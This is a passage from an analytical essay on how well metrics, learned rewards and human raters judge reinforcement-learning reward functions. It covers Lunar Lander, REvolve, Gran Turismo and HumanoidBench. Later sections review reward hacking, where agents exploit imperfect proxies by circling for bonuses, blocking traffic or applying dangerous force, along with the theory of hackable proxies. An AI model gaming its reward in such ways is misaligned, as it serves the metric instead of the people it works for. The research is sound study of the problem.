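|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
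| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |

In 34 of the 43 pairs of participants with different success rates, the person with the higher coefficient also had the higher success rate. This relationship is fairly strong, but most of it comes from the four participants with the lowest coefficients, who all had a success rate of zero.

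The three lowest coefficients belong to reward functions with obvious mistakes. One gave the lander 20 points for crashing. The other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad, perhaps because the feature called "progress towards the pad" measured the change in distance, and so needed a negative weight to reward progress. A low coefficient is a useful warning of errors like these, although one of these participants could see the coefficient and still stopped at 0.42.

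Further up the table, the coefficient is a poor predictor of success in the test flights. The function with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This ranks safe landings above everything else in the recorded clips, but it gives an agent that has never landed no information about how to do so. Only 17% of the test flights with this function succeeded.

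The reward function at 0.68 failed completely, while a similar one at 0.62 succeeded every time. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing and deducted 10 for a crash, but the one that failed also deducted 0.1 for each engine on every step it fired. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a landing bonus of 10 after 200 steps is worth only 1.3 at the start. An engine that fires on half of those steps subtracts about 4.3. If both engines do so, the return from landing is about −7.3, whereas crashing after 80 steps without using them gives −4.5. These figures ignore the smaller terms, but they suggest that the agent may have got a higher return by crashing.

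The reward function supplied with Lunar Lander is the most striking exception. Its coefficient is only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad in every test. Part of the disagreement may arise because the function and the expert rank failures differently. The function subtracts 100 for a crash and 0.3 for each step with the main engine on. With the same discounting, a crash after 100 steps lowers the return by 37, while a crash after 300 steps lowers it by 5, plus at most 10 for the extra fuel. Other things being equal, the function therefore ranks the long hover above the quick crash, and the expert ranked them the other way round. This difference lowers the coefficient but hardly affects an agent that has learned to land.

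### Human labels, but still a metric at the end

In the Hungry-Thirsty study, the ranking and the evaluation of the agents both came from the same metric, so the two could not use different criteria. The Lunar Lander labels came from someone who also cared about speed and fuel, which the landing-pad metric does not measure. A reward function could therefore score well on the metric without satisfying the expert.

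The labels were not fully independent of the metric, however. The expert knew that accurate landing was the objective, and the researchers told participants to prioritize landing on the pad. The expert also co-wrote the paper, and so may have known how the study would measure success. An outside expert might have valued a gentle touchdown more, or refused to rank one crash above another.

The final evaluation still used a metric. Suppose one reward function trains an agent that lands on the pad in 95% of flights but hovers for a long time first, while another trains an agent that lands quickly in 90% of flights. The first agent scores higher on the metric, but the expert preferred the faster of two good landings and so might well prefer the second agent.

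The researchers could have tested this by showing unlabelled clips of the trained agents to the expert, or preferably to somebody outside the team. Without that test, we can't tell from a 63% success rate how well the agents satisfied the expert. The lack of a test probably matters little when success rates are very high or very low, because nobody with the expert's stated aim would choose an agent that never reaches the pad.

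### Rewards learned from human labels

Because participants still needed dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm learn the eight weights from the expert's 148 choices. They ran it ten times with Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the coefficient, and ten times with the standard cross-entropy loss.

They then tried two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper. Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to a target, and Hopper has one leg and has to move forward. A neural network learned a reward directly from the robot's state and actions, without a list of features. Seven people provided the labels for Reacher and six for Hopper, and the researchers trained separate reward models for each person.

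| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing-pad success | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, average return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, average return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC had a better average than cross-entropy on all three tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The difference on Reacher came closest, with a p-value of 0.055. More than 60% of the average difference on Reacher came from one annotator, whose labels led to a return of −21 with Soft-TAC and −53 with cross-entropy.

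On Lunar Lander, the weights learned with Soft-TAC did significantly better than those of participants who worked without the coefficient, and about as well as those of participants who used it. This favours automatic learning, but the algorithm had all 148 pairs to learn from, while the participants had watched only 15.

The cross-entropy result for Lunar Lander also shows that a reward function with a high coefficient can still fail to produce a successful agent. The ten results averaged 50% with a standard error of 16.67 percentage points, which is possible only if five reward functions produced agents that always landed on the pad and five produced agents that never did. All ten had coefficients between 0.80 and 0.85, higher than those of almost every participant. Some of the failures may have been bad luck in training, since it seems that each function was used to train only one agent.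 But a practitioner could have learned almost nothing from the ten coefficients about which functions would work.

On Reacher and Hopper, the learned rewards did far worse than the environment's own reward. Either the algorithm failed to learn what the annotators wanted, or they wanted something that the environment's reward doesn't measure.

For Hopper, poor learning looks more likely. The standard reward gives the robot about 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus points for forward speed, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still for a whole episode would therefore score about 1,000, which is close to the average for the learned rewards. The averages don't prove that the agents stood still, but agents that barely moved would hardly have satisfied annotators who were rating how well the robot moved forward.

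Reacher is less clear because its standard reward deducts points for both the distance between the arm's tip and the target and the force the motors apply. An annotator watching a video can see the distance but can only guess at the force. The annotator could therefore rank an arm highly for reaching the target even if its violent movements earned it a poor return.

Results also varied by annotator. With Soft-TAC, the average return on Reacher ranged from −13.3 for one person's labels to −48.4 for another's. The labels that produced −48.4 did about as badly with cross-entropy (−51.8), so the problem was probably the labels, or how well a network could learn from them, rather than the loss. That annotator may have been careless, or may have consistently valued something else.

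Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. Muslimani and colleagues could train the same networks on labels generated from the environment's reward. If the returns were still poor, the learning method would be the cause. They could also show each annotator two agents, one trained on the reward learned from that person's labels and one trained on the environment's reward. If the annotator preferred the second agent, that would confirm that the learned reward had missed what they wanted.

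### Rankings, pairs and ratings

The Reacher and Hopper annotators watched and rated clips one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. Muslimani and colleagues then converted the ratings into preferences: whenever two clips had different ratings, the higher-rated one counted as preferred. On Reacher, about 159 ratings per person produced some 9,900 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because one careless rating can affect up to 158 of them.

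The amount of work depends heavily on how the question is put. Suppose the driving examiner has to judge 25 taxi drives:

| Method | What the examiner does | Pairs with a known order |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each drive from 1 to 5 | 25 ratings | 250, if she uses each rating five times |
| Insert each drive into a sorted list | At most 94 comparisons | 300 |
| Compare every pair | 300 comparisons | 300 |

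Ratings take the least work, but they leave drives within a class unordered. Sorting puts every drive in order, but it relies on transitive preferences, and an early mistake can put a drive in the wrong half of the list. Comparing every pair is slow, but it is the only one of the three methods that would reveal circular preferences.

The experts ranked the 79 Gran Turismo races in groups of three to five, which is a compromise. Their rankings produced 118 pairs, and showing each pair separately would have meant playing 236 videos.

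The ratings came from a study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which argues for rating clips over comparing them in pairs. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, while a five-level rating can provide up to 2.3. Ratings can also show that both clips are bad, which a preference cannot. The paper cites a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less effort than comparing and were more successful at it. Participants in the paper's own study reported a low workload, but the results varied substantially from person to person.

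The paper's method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose the examiner has rated drives as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). The program picks one drive from each class, ranks the three by return and compares their ranks with her ratings. If the reward function ranks the neutral drive last and the bad one in the middle, each is one place out, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. In practice, R4 smooths the ranks so that small changes in the reward change the loss.

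An older method from White and colleagues pulls the returns of all drives in a class towards the same value. R4 lets returns within a class differ, which makes sense because two good drives need not be equally good. The paper proves that if the ratings contain no mistakes and some available reward function fits them, R4's best solutions are exactly the reward functions that put every higher-rated drive above every lower-rated one.

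But people's standards may change as they rate. An examiner who has watched 50 crashes may call the first completed trip good, then rate a similar trip as neutral a week later. R4 can allow for this by splitting or merging the classes during training. The problem was one reason Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had people compare pairs instead in *REvolve*. Their agents improved from one round to the next, so a rating scale that suited the early agents would have needed adjusting for the later ones. A choice between an early agent and a late one remains valid however much standards rise.

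People still disagree when they compare pairs. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of racing agents by how well the agents won races while driving fairly. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 78.5% of the time. Without ties, that corresponds to a coefficient of 0.57, so a reward function that perfectly reproduced one person's choices would average only about 0.57 with another person's. Without similar figures for ratings and full rankings of the same races, it's unclear which method gives the most consistent answers.

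### Choosing reward functions by watching trained agents

The coefficient checks a reward function against previously recorded behaviour. In REvolve, the system built by Hazra and colleagues, people instead judge the behaviour that each reward function produces. This can expose problems that recorded clips don't show, such as a reward that is too sparse to learn from or one that encourages a new kind of bad driving.

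The language model GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code, and the researchers train an agent on each. Evaluators watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes to show what was good or bad. GPT-4 then receives the evaluators' comments and writes new reward functions by changing one part of a successful function or combining parts of two. The process runs for seven rounds.

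The Elo system used in chess converts the evaluators' choices into scores. Every agent starts at 1,500. When two agents with equal scores meet, the winner takes 16 points from the loser. A winner that was 200 points behind takes about 24. Reward functions stay in the pool if their agents score at least the average of their group.

In each round, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each, which took less than half an hour of viewing per person. Training took much longer. In the driving task, it ran for about 50 hours per round on 16 high-end graphics processors, or roughly two weeks for all seven rounds.

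Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robotic hand that opens a door. They compared it with Eureka, an earlier system that keeps only the best reward function from each round. Both systems ran in two versions, one with human feedback and one with a hand-written metric and training statistics. A new group of evaluators then compared the best agents, with these Elo scores:

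| | Driving | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | n/a | n/a |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback led to a higher score than automatic feedback in all six comparisons. In driving, the two versions of REvolve are 46 points apart, which implies that evaluators would choose the version with human feedback about 57% of the time. The gap between that version and the expert-designed reward implies about 74%. These percentages are rough because every agent started with the same score and the paper gives no margins of error.

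This design avoids the main weakness of the Lunar Lander study, because people who had not guided the search judged the final agents. The agents developed with human feedback also scored higher on the hand-written metric, even though the automatic version had used that metric to select its reward functions. Human feedback was apparently useful for more than expressing goals the metric left out. Hazra and colleagues suggest that it was more detailed than the automatic feedback, which for the humanoid was mostly about speed.

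GPT-4 also received the evaluators' comments, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from their preferences. A version with human choices but no comments would have separated the two. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each search with only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may not hold with more seeds.

### Filtering candidates before training

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* describes a system designed to avoid some of that training. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions, and the system trains agents only on the five with the highest coefficients. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, then compares every pair of the five agents. One of the researchers describes what the winning agent did well or badly, and the language model uses this description in the next round.

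The vision-language model agreed with people's choices 74.1% of the time, close to the 78.5% agreement between people. But the model also received data from the game, such as the cars' positions and speeds. With only the video, which is all that people had, its agreement fell to 63.0%, so it was worse than people at interpreting the video.

The filter itself had too few preferences to be much use. It had none in the first round and 30 in the last, but the coefficient was not clearly better than guessing until there were around 100.

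The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. One wrote a single reward function per round, so it had nothing to filter or choose between, but it still received the researcher's comments. The other kept the filter and the comparisons but replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's. A final agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained on Sony's expert-designed reward function.

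| | Full system | One reward function per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than Sony's agent | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the largest difference. Without them, seven of the ten final agents broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track, even though the vision-language model had agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. One reason may be that the model can only choose among the available agents. If all five drive into other cars, so does the one it picks, but a person who watches that agent can tell the language model to penalise contact more heavily.

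The evidence for filtering and choosing is much weaker. The differences between ten valid agents and eight, and between three wins over Sony's agent and one, could easily be due to chance. A single author also wrote all the human comments, so another person's comments might have led to different agents.

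## How closely metrics match human judgement

Comparing a metric's scores with people's scores for the same recordings shows how well the metric can replace a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) makes this comparison for four collections of simulated tasks. The metrics' scores matched people's well for a robot arm that opens drawers and moves objects, but poorly for a humanoid robot that is supposed to walk.

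### How benchmark scores select reward functions

The paper studies systems that design reward functions automatically, such as REvolve. In its main experiments, the language model Claude Opus 5 writes eight reward functions from a description of the task, without access to the benchmark's reference reward. The researchers train a policy on each reward function, score the policies and give the model feedback, and the model then writes eight more. After five rounds, most of the systems have trained 40 policies, and each search returns one reward function.

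Most of the systems use a score to decide which candidates to keep. On the Meta-World collection, the score is whether the robot completed the task, and on the others it is the reference reward. The paper's version of REvolve also uses these scores, although the original relied on human evaluators. Other systems use a vision-language model during the search instead of these scores. The model rates how fully the policy completed the task, based on 20 frames from a run.

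The researchers also tried checking candidate reward functions before training, using a ranking of only two behaviours. A candidate passed if it gave a scripted expert more reward than a policy that moved at random. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed. This comparison was too easy for the result to count against fuller rankings, but it shows that a useful ranking needs some difficult comparisons.

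### Two raters and 257 clips

Between them, two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies for completion, meaning whether the robot achieved the task. They also rated 214 of the clips for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task in the way the rater expected. Both scales had five points. The clips came in random order with their source hidden, but both raters knew the purpose of the study.

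The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Tasks | Clips | Correlation (95% interval) | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm moves objects, doors and drawers | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | Simple simulated bodies run, swim, balance or reach | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
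| Assistax | A robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The correlation is Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of two sets of scores and runs from −1 to 1, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If the scores were normally distributed, a ρ of 0.78 would mean that the raters and the benchmark put about 79% of pairs in the same order, and a ρ of 0.26 would mean about 59%.

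The intervals are wide. Assistax has only five tasks, and its interval runs from no correlation to nearly the Meta-World figure. HumanoidBench has only two tasks, so its interval understates the uncertainty. The researchers also chose clips with a range of benchmark scores for each task. The last few candidates in an engineer's search would be closer in quality, so the metric would probably agree with people less often.

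On the clips that both raters saw, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. On Meta-World, then, the benchmark matched human ratings almost as closely as the two raters matched each other. But the correlations between raters come from only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so one rater alone judged most of the clips in the study.

Naturalness was also harder to rate consistently. When raters unknowingly saw a clip again, their two ratings correlated at 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. Some of the disagreement about naturalness therefore comes from raters changing their minds rather than from differences in taste.

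In the three collections where the researchers asked about naturalness, the naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the benchmark score. People rated 75 clips high on completion, and an engineer who selected only for completion would have accepted all of them, including 11 with a low naturalness rating.

On high-scoring clips, a vision-language model's completion ratings were less accurate than people's, differing from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. On low-scoring clips, the model was about as accurate as people. It could therefore help to discard failures, but it would be less reliable for choosing the best policy.

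### High scores for strange behaviour

HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second, and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to take steps. Of the 67 learned policies in the study, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

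The reward itself doesn't distinguish walking or crawling from some odd movements, so even a perfect learning algorithm would not prevent them. Because reinforcement learning often produces odd movements, the researchers checked whether the training method was the cause by writing two policies by hand. One robot hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a reward comparable to that of the learned policies.

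When the paper compares reward-design systems on HumanoidBench, it uses a different metric, the average forward speed of the final policies. A robot that rocks in place would score badly on this metric because its average speed is close to zero, but the hopping robot could still score well.

The raters marked the humanoids down for style, but they also scored them at only 0.10 on completion. They thought the robots were failing to walk, more than that they were walking badly.

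The most worrying example comes from Assistax, where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which includes a term for contact force, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. According to the paper, which cites a safety standard for robots that work beside people, this is enough to cause severe pain.

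In this case, the evidence against the metric came from other measurements. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax formula meant to represent the patient's preferences. A person watching the video might not have noticed a problem, because force is hard to see.

### Two explanations for a low correlation

A metric and a person can disagree because the metric leaves out something the person wants, or because the person can't see what the metric measures. In the first case the engineer should change the metric, and in the second he should give the person better information or trust the metric more.

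The averages in the table support the first explanation for HumanoidBench, where people gave lower ratings than the benchmark did because its reward counts movements that nobody would call walking, as the scripted policies show. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, which supports the second explanation. The second explanation probably applies to MuJoCo too, because several of its tasks depend on speed, which is difficult to judge by eye.

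The scratching robot fits both explanations. The reference reward gave too little weight to a dangerous force, and a viewer could not see that force. If the viewer and the reference reward had both scored this clip highly, the correlation between them would have risen. Agreement between a person and a metric therefore does not prove that either is right.

The correlation on HumanoidBench is low (0.26) partly because nearly every clip was rated close to the minimum, which leaves little order in the ratings for a metric to match. The gap between the averages (0.33 and 0.10) is better evidence against the reward than the correlation is.

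Researchers could test the two explanations by showing the same clips to two groups of raters, giving only the second group a closer camera view and a display of speed and contact force. If the second group's ratings were closer to the metric, the first group had lacked information. If they were no closer, or further away, the metric would be leaving something out. I expect the Assistax ratings to move towards the benchmark and the humanoid ratings to stay where they are. However, seeing a contact force of 3 kilonewtons should move the raters' scores for the scratching robot sharply away from the reference reward.

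Asking more people to watch the original clips would not settle the matter, because they would all share the same blind spot.

### Volunteers choosing rewards from videos

The same problem arises when researchers decide that a person has made a mistake. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, first reported in *ICPL*, in which seven volunteers chose reward functions for tasks in IsaacGym, a robot simulator. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote six reward functions and the researchers trained an agent on each. A volunteer watched videos of the agents and picked the best and the worst, and the model used these choices to write the next six functions. A parallel version used the task score instead of a volunteer to make the choices.

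The table shows average final scores for the five harder tasks. Higher is better, and the quadcopter's score is the negative of its distance from the target.

| | Volunteer chose | Task score chose | One reward function, no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: hover at a point | −0.018 | −0.020 | −0.356 |
| Ant: run fast | 11.1 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Humanoid: run fast | 8.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| ShadowHand: turn an object | 10.7 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
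| AllegroHand: turn an object | 24.1 | 25.0 | 15.5 |

Yu and colleagues report that the volunteers' choices were usually close to those based on the task score. Consistent with this, the volunteers' agents did almost as well on most tasks as those from score-based selection. The comparison also favours the task score, because it was used both to choose the reward functions and to judge the results. With only five runs per task, some of the gaps could be due to chance. Trying 30 reward functions would probably have produced some of the improvement over a single one, whoever made the choices.

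The largest relative gap was on ShadowHand, where the volunteers had the least information to judge by. They could not work out how far the object was from its target angle at each moment, so they watched how often a new target appeared. For the running tasks, they compared how long the robots took to cover the same distance and also considered posture.

In one humanoid run, the six agents in the first round had task scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer, who could not see these scores, rejected the two worst agents because they mostly spun around, and rejected two others because they were slower. The volunteer then chose the agent with 4.52 over the one with 5.94. These two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare. Choosing one agent from six implies five comparisons, one between the winner and each of the others, and the volunteer's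 choice agreed with the task scores on four of them.

Yu and colleagues call the fifth choice an error based on the task score. This seems reasonable, because the instruction was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible and the volunteer was trying to judge speed. The volunteer could not see precisely what the metric measured, as the second explanation suggests. But a volunteer who preferred the slower robot's posture might have made the same choice deliberately, and the task score alone is not enough to distinguish that preference from an error. In the fourth round, the volunteer chose an agent with a score of 6.36 over one with 6.81. Yu and colleagues don't explain why, so this may also have been either a misjudgement or a preference. Asking the volunteer to explain each choice before revealing the scores would help to distinguish the two.

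The mistake did little lasting damage. The scores of the chosen agents were 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98 over the five rounds.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the humanoid jump like a real person, a task for which they had no good metric. The obvious formula would check whether the robot left the ground. Without human guidance, the most common result was a robot that raised one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy that formula. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the ground, though the formula would have ranked it lower. In later rounds, the robot learned to bend both legs and lower its upper body before jumping.

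Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the resulting jump to one produced by a reward function that a language model had selected from 30 candidates. Agreement was strong, but it concerned a single pair of videos, so it doesn't measure how often people would prefer the behaviour produced with human guidance. The test also compared guidance from a person with selection by a language model, not with the simple formula.

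### Progress and quality on real robots

People have scored far more varied behaviour on real robots. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised 612 comparisons between seven robot policies at seven universities. Each evaluator chose a task, such as picking up a piece of paper, and ran two policies in turn from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each run's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better, and explained why in writing.

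Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used these runs to test three reward models that watch a robot and score its behaviour at each step. Researchers often evaluate such models by value-order correlation, which measures whether a model's scores rise over the course of a video of a successful run. Tian and colleagues object that this measures only a rough sense of progress. A program that ignored the video and returned the number of seconds elapsed would get a perfect score.

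One study ranked the runs of each task by the evaluators' scores and counted how often each of three models put a pair of runs in the same order. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tasks that involved using a tool, they agreed on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. If there are no ties, these ranges correspond to Kendall's tau coefficients of 0.44 to 0.54 and 0.04 to 0.24.

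In two examples, models failed to penalize a robot for doing a task badly as it got closer to finishing. In the first, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl with the lid, but all three models gave it high rewards. In the second, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores as the nuts fell.

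The human ranking may share some of this weakness. Atreya and colleagues defined the 0–100 score as the greatest progress the robot made on the task. An evaluator who followed this definition literally could give full marks to a robot that knocked something over before finishing the job. Tian and colleagues built their ranking from these scores, although the evaluators had also said which run they preferred, by whatever criteria they chose. Testing the models against those preferences would have fit the criticism of progress-based metrics better.

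Tian and colleagues argue that the models do badly because they have seen too few failures. Giving one model written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding examples of how to score a failure step by step improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks.

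They also consider the objection that the models lack information about force, touch and sound. They reply that people judge these runs accurately without it, so its absence can't fully explain the models' mistakes. This is convincing for a spilled nut or a struck bowl, which anyone can see on the video, but less so for the RoboArena scores, because the evaluators ran the robots themselves and could presumably hear a collision or look more closely at the result. It also doesn't apply to the scratching robot, because a person could easily miss its dangerous force.

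## What happens when an imperfect proxy is optimised

A metric can agree with people about recorded behaviour and still be a bad target. The recordings usually come from agents or people who were not trying to maximise that metric. An engineer who picks the highest scorer, or trains an agent to raise its score, gets behaviour with an unusually high score. The score may be high because the behaviour is good or because the metric overrates it.

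Optimising an imperfect proxy can go wrong at two stages. When the engineer selects a reward function by its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, he may pick one that matches the expert's ranking of the recorded drives only by chance. When he trains an agent on that function, the agent tries behaviour that nobody recorded, and may find some that the function scores too highly.

### Choosing the best of 100

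Suppose the engineer has 100 candidate reward functions. Each has a true value, which is how good an agent trained on it would be, and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The true values and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is a fair guide, because it puts 75% of pairs of candidates in the right order.

The largest of 100 draws from this distribution averages about 2.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True values and errors vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

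The engineer still does much better than if he had chosen at random, which would give an average of 0, though he would get 2.5 if he could see the true values. More candidates would help. With 10,000, the winner's score averages 5.4 and its true value averages 2.7. When the errors are normal, the winner's true value is lower than its score on average, but selecting by score doesn't do harm.

Heavy-tailed errors are different because very large errors are much more common. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but puts about 3% of draws more than 20 units from the centre. The winning score among 100 candidates is then typically about 46, and nearly all of it is error. The winner's true value averages only 0.06, so selection achieves almost nothing. With ten candidates, that average would be about 0.4. Searching more candidates makes the result worse because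 it raises the chance of finding an enormous error.

The coefficient never exceeds 1, so it can't contain errors of that size. That limit doesn't apply to returns, which an agent in training tries to raise. As the earlier example of 12 drives showed, a reward function can rank a crash above a parked car and still score 0.97.

### A perfect score and a bad agent

Suppose the examiner ranks 12 drives along the same route from smoothest to roughest. Every car passes the same ten checkpoints and arrives, and the drives differ only in the number of hard brakes, from 0 to 11.

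One candidate reward function gives 1 point each time the car passes a checkpoint and deducts 0.5 for each hard brake. Without discounting, the returns are 10, 9.5, 9 and so on down to 4.5. All 66 pairs match the expert's ranking, so the coefficient is 1.

The engineer then trains an agent on this function. The first checkpoint is at a roundabout, and a car that circles the roundabout passes the checkpoint on every lap. After 100 laps without a hard brake, the car has 100 points, ten times as many as the best recorded drive. The car never reaches its destination, so the examiner would rank it last.

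The examiner ranked the drives correctly, but no recorded car passed a checkpoint twice, so a reward for every pass and a reward for only the first pass fit the ranking equally well. Another thousand ordinary drives wouldn't change this. Even if every pass is rewarded, the agent might not learn to circle the roundabout for repeated rewards, especially if its training begins from ordinary driving and ends early. A perfect coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee a good agent.

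### Hacking in experiments

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites, among other cases, a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied such failures systematically. The researchers wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, trained agents on them and compared the results with the true rewards. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. The other four show that an imperfect proxy sometimes works well enough. Because the researchers built the proxies to study this problem, five in nine is not an estimate of how often practitioners' rewards fail.

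In some of the failures, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. An engineer who inspected the agent before the collapse would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

The omissions behind these failures can look minor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes several of the same tasks. In one, an agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent's cars block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway moves fast but nobody else can join. In another, the agent sets pandemic restrictions using a proxy that leaves out their political cost, and it keeps restrictions tight even when infections are low.

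### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they disagree about which of two policies is better. In symbols, a set of policies must contain some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Ties don't count as disagreement.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward for cleaning each room is 1. Suppose the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is then safe, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than another. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true return.

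Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A second policy always cleans the kitchen, which gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true return.

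Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

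An expert's ranking covers a finite list of drives. A reward function is unhackable on that list if it reverses none of her preferences and those preferences follow the true returns. Ties may lower the function's coefficient below 1, but it is still unhackable on the list. This guarantee can extend to every policy only if the function also agrees with her about every gamble, which a ranking of single drives does not test.

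The definition is very strict, because it counts a disagreement even if the agent would never find the behaviour involved. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a dishwashing reward that ignores the climate does little harm. They suggest that a looser definition could count misordered policies and assume how likely training is to encounter each one. The coefficient already counts misordered pairs, but these come from the recordings, and training may produce a very different mixture of behaviour.

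They advise training a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. They also acknowledge that people have so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

### Low average error

A reward function can be almost exactly right on average and still train a bad agent. Suppose only one recorded step in 100,000 passes a checkpoint for a second time. A reward function that overrates such steps by 1 point and is correct everywhere else has an average error of 0.00001 on the recorded steps. But a car that circles the roundabout collects the extra point on every lap.

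*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret, meaning that the trained policy performs nearly as well as the best one. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic sets of data allow high regret. How low the error must be depends on how well the data cover what the agent might do.

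No value of the coefficient gives a comparable guarantee, as the roundabout example shows. To use the theorem, the engineer would need an estimate of the numerical error, and a ranking does not provide one.

### Correlation under familiar behaviour

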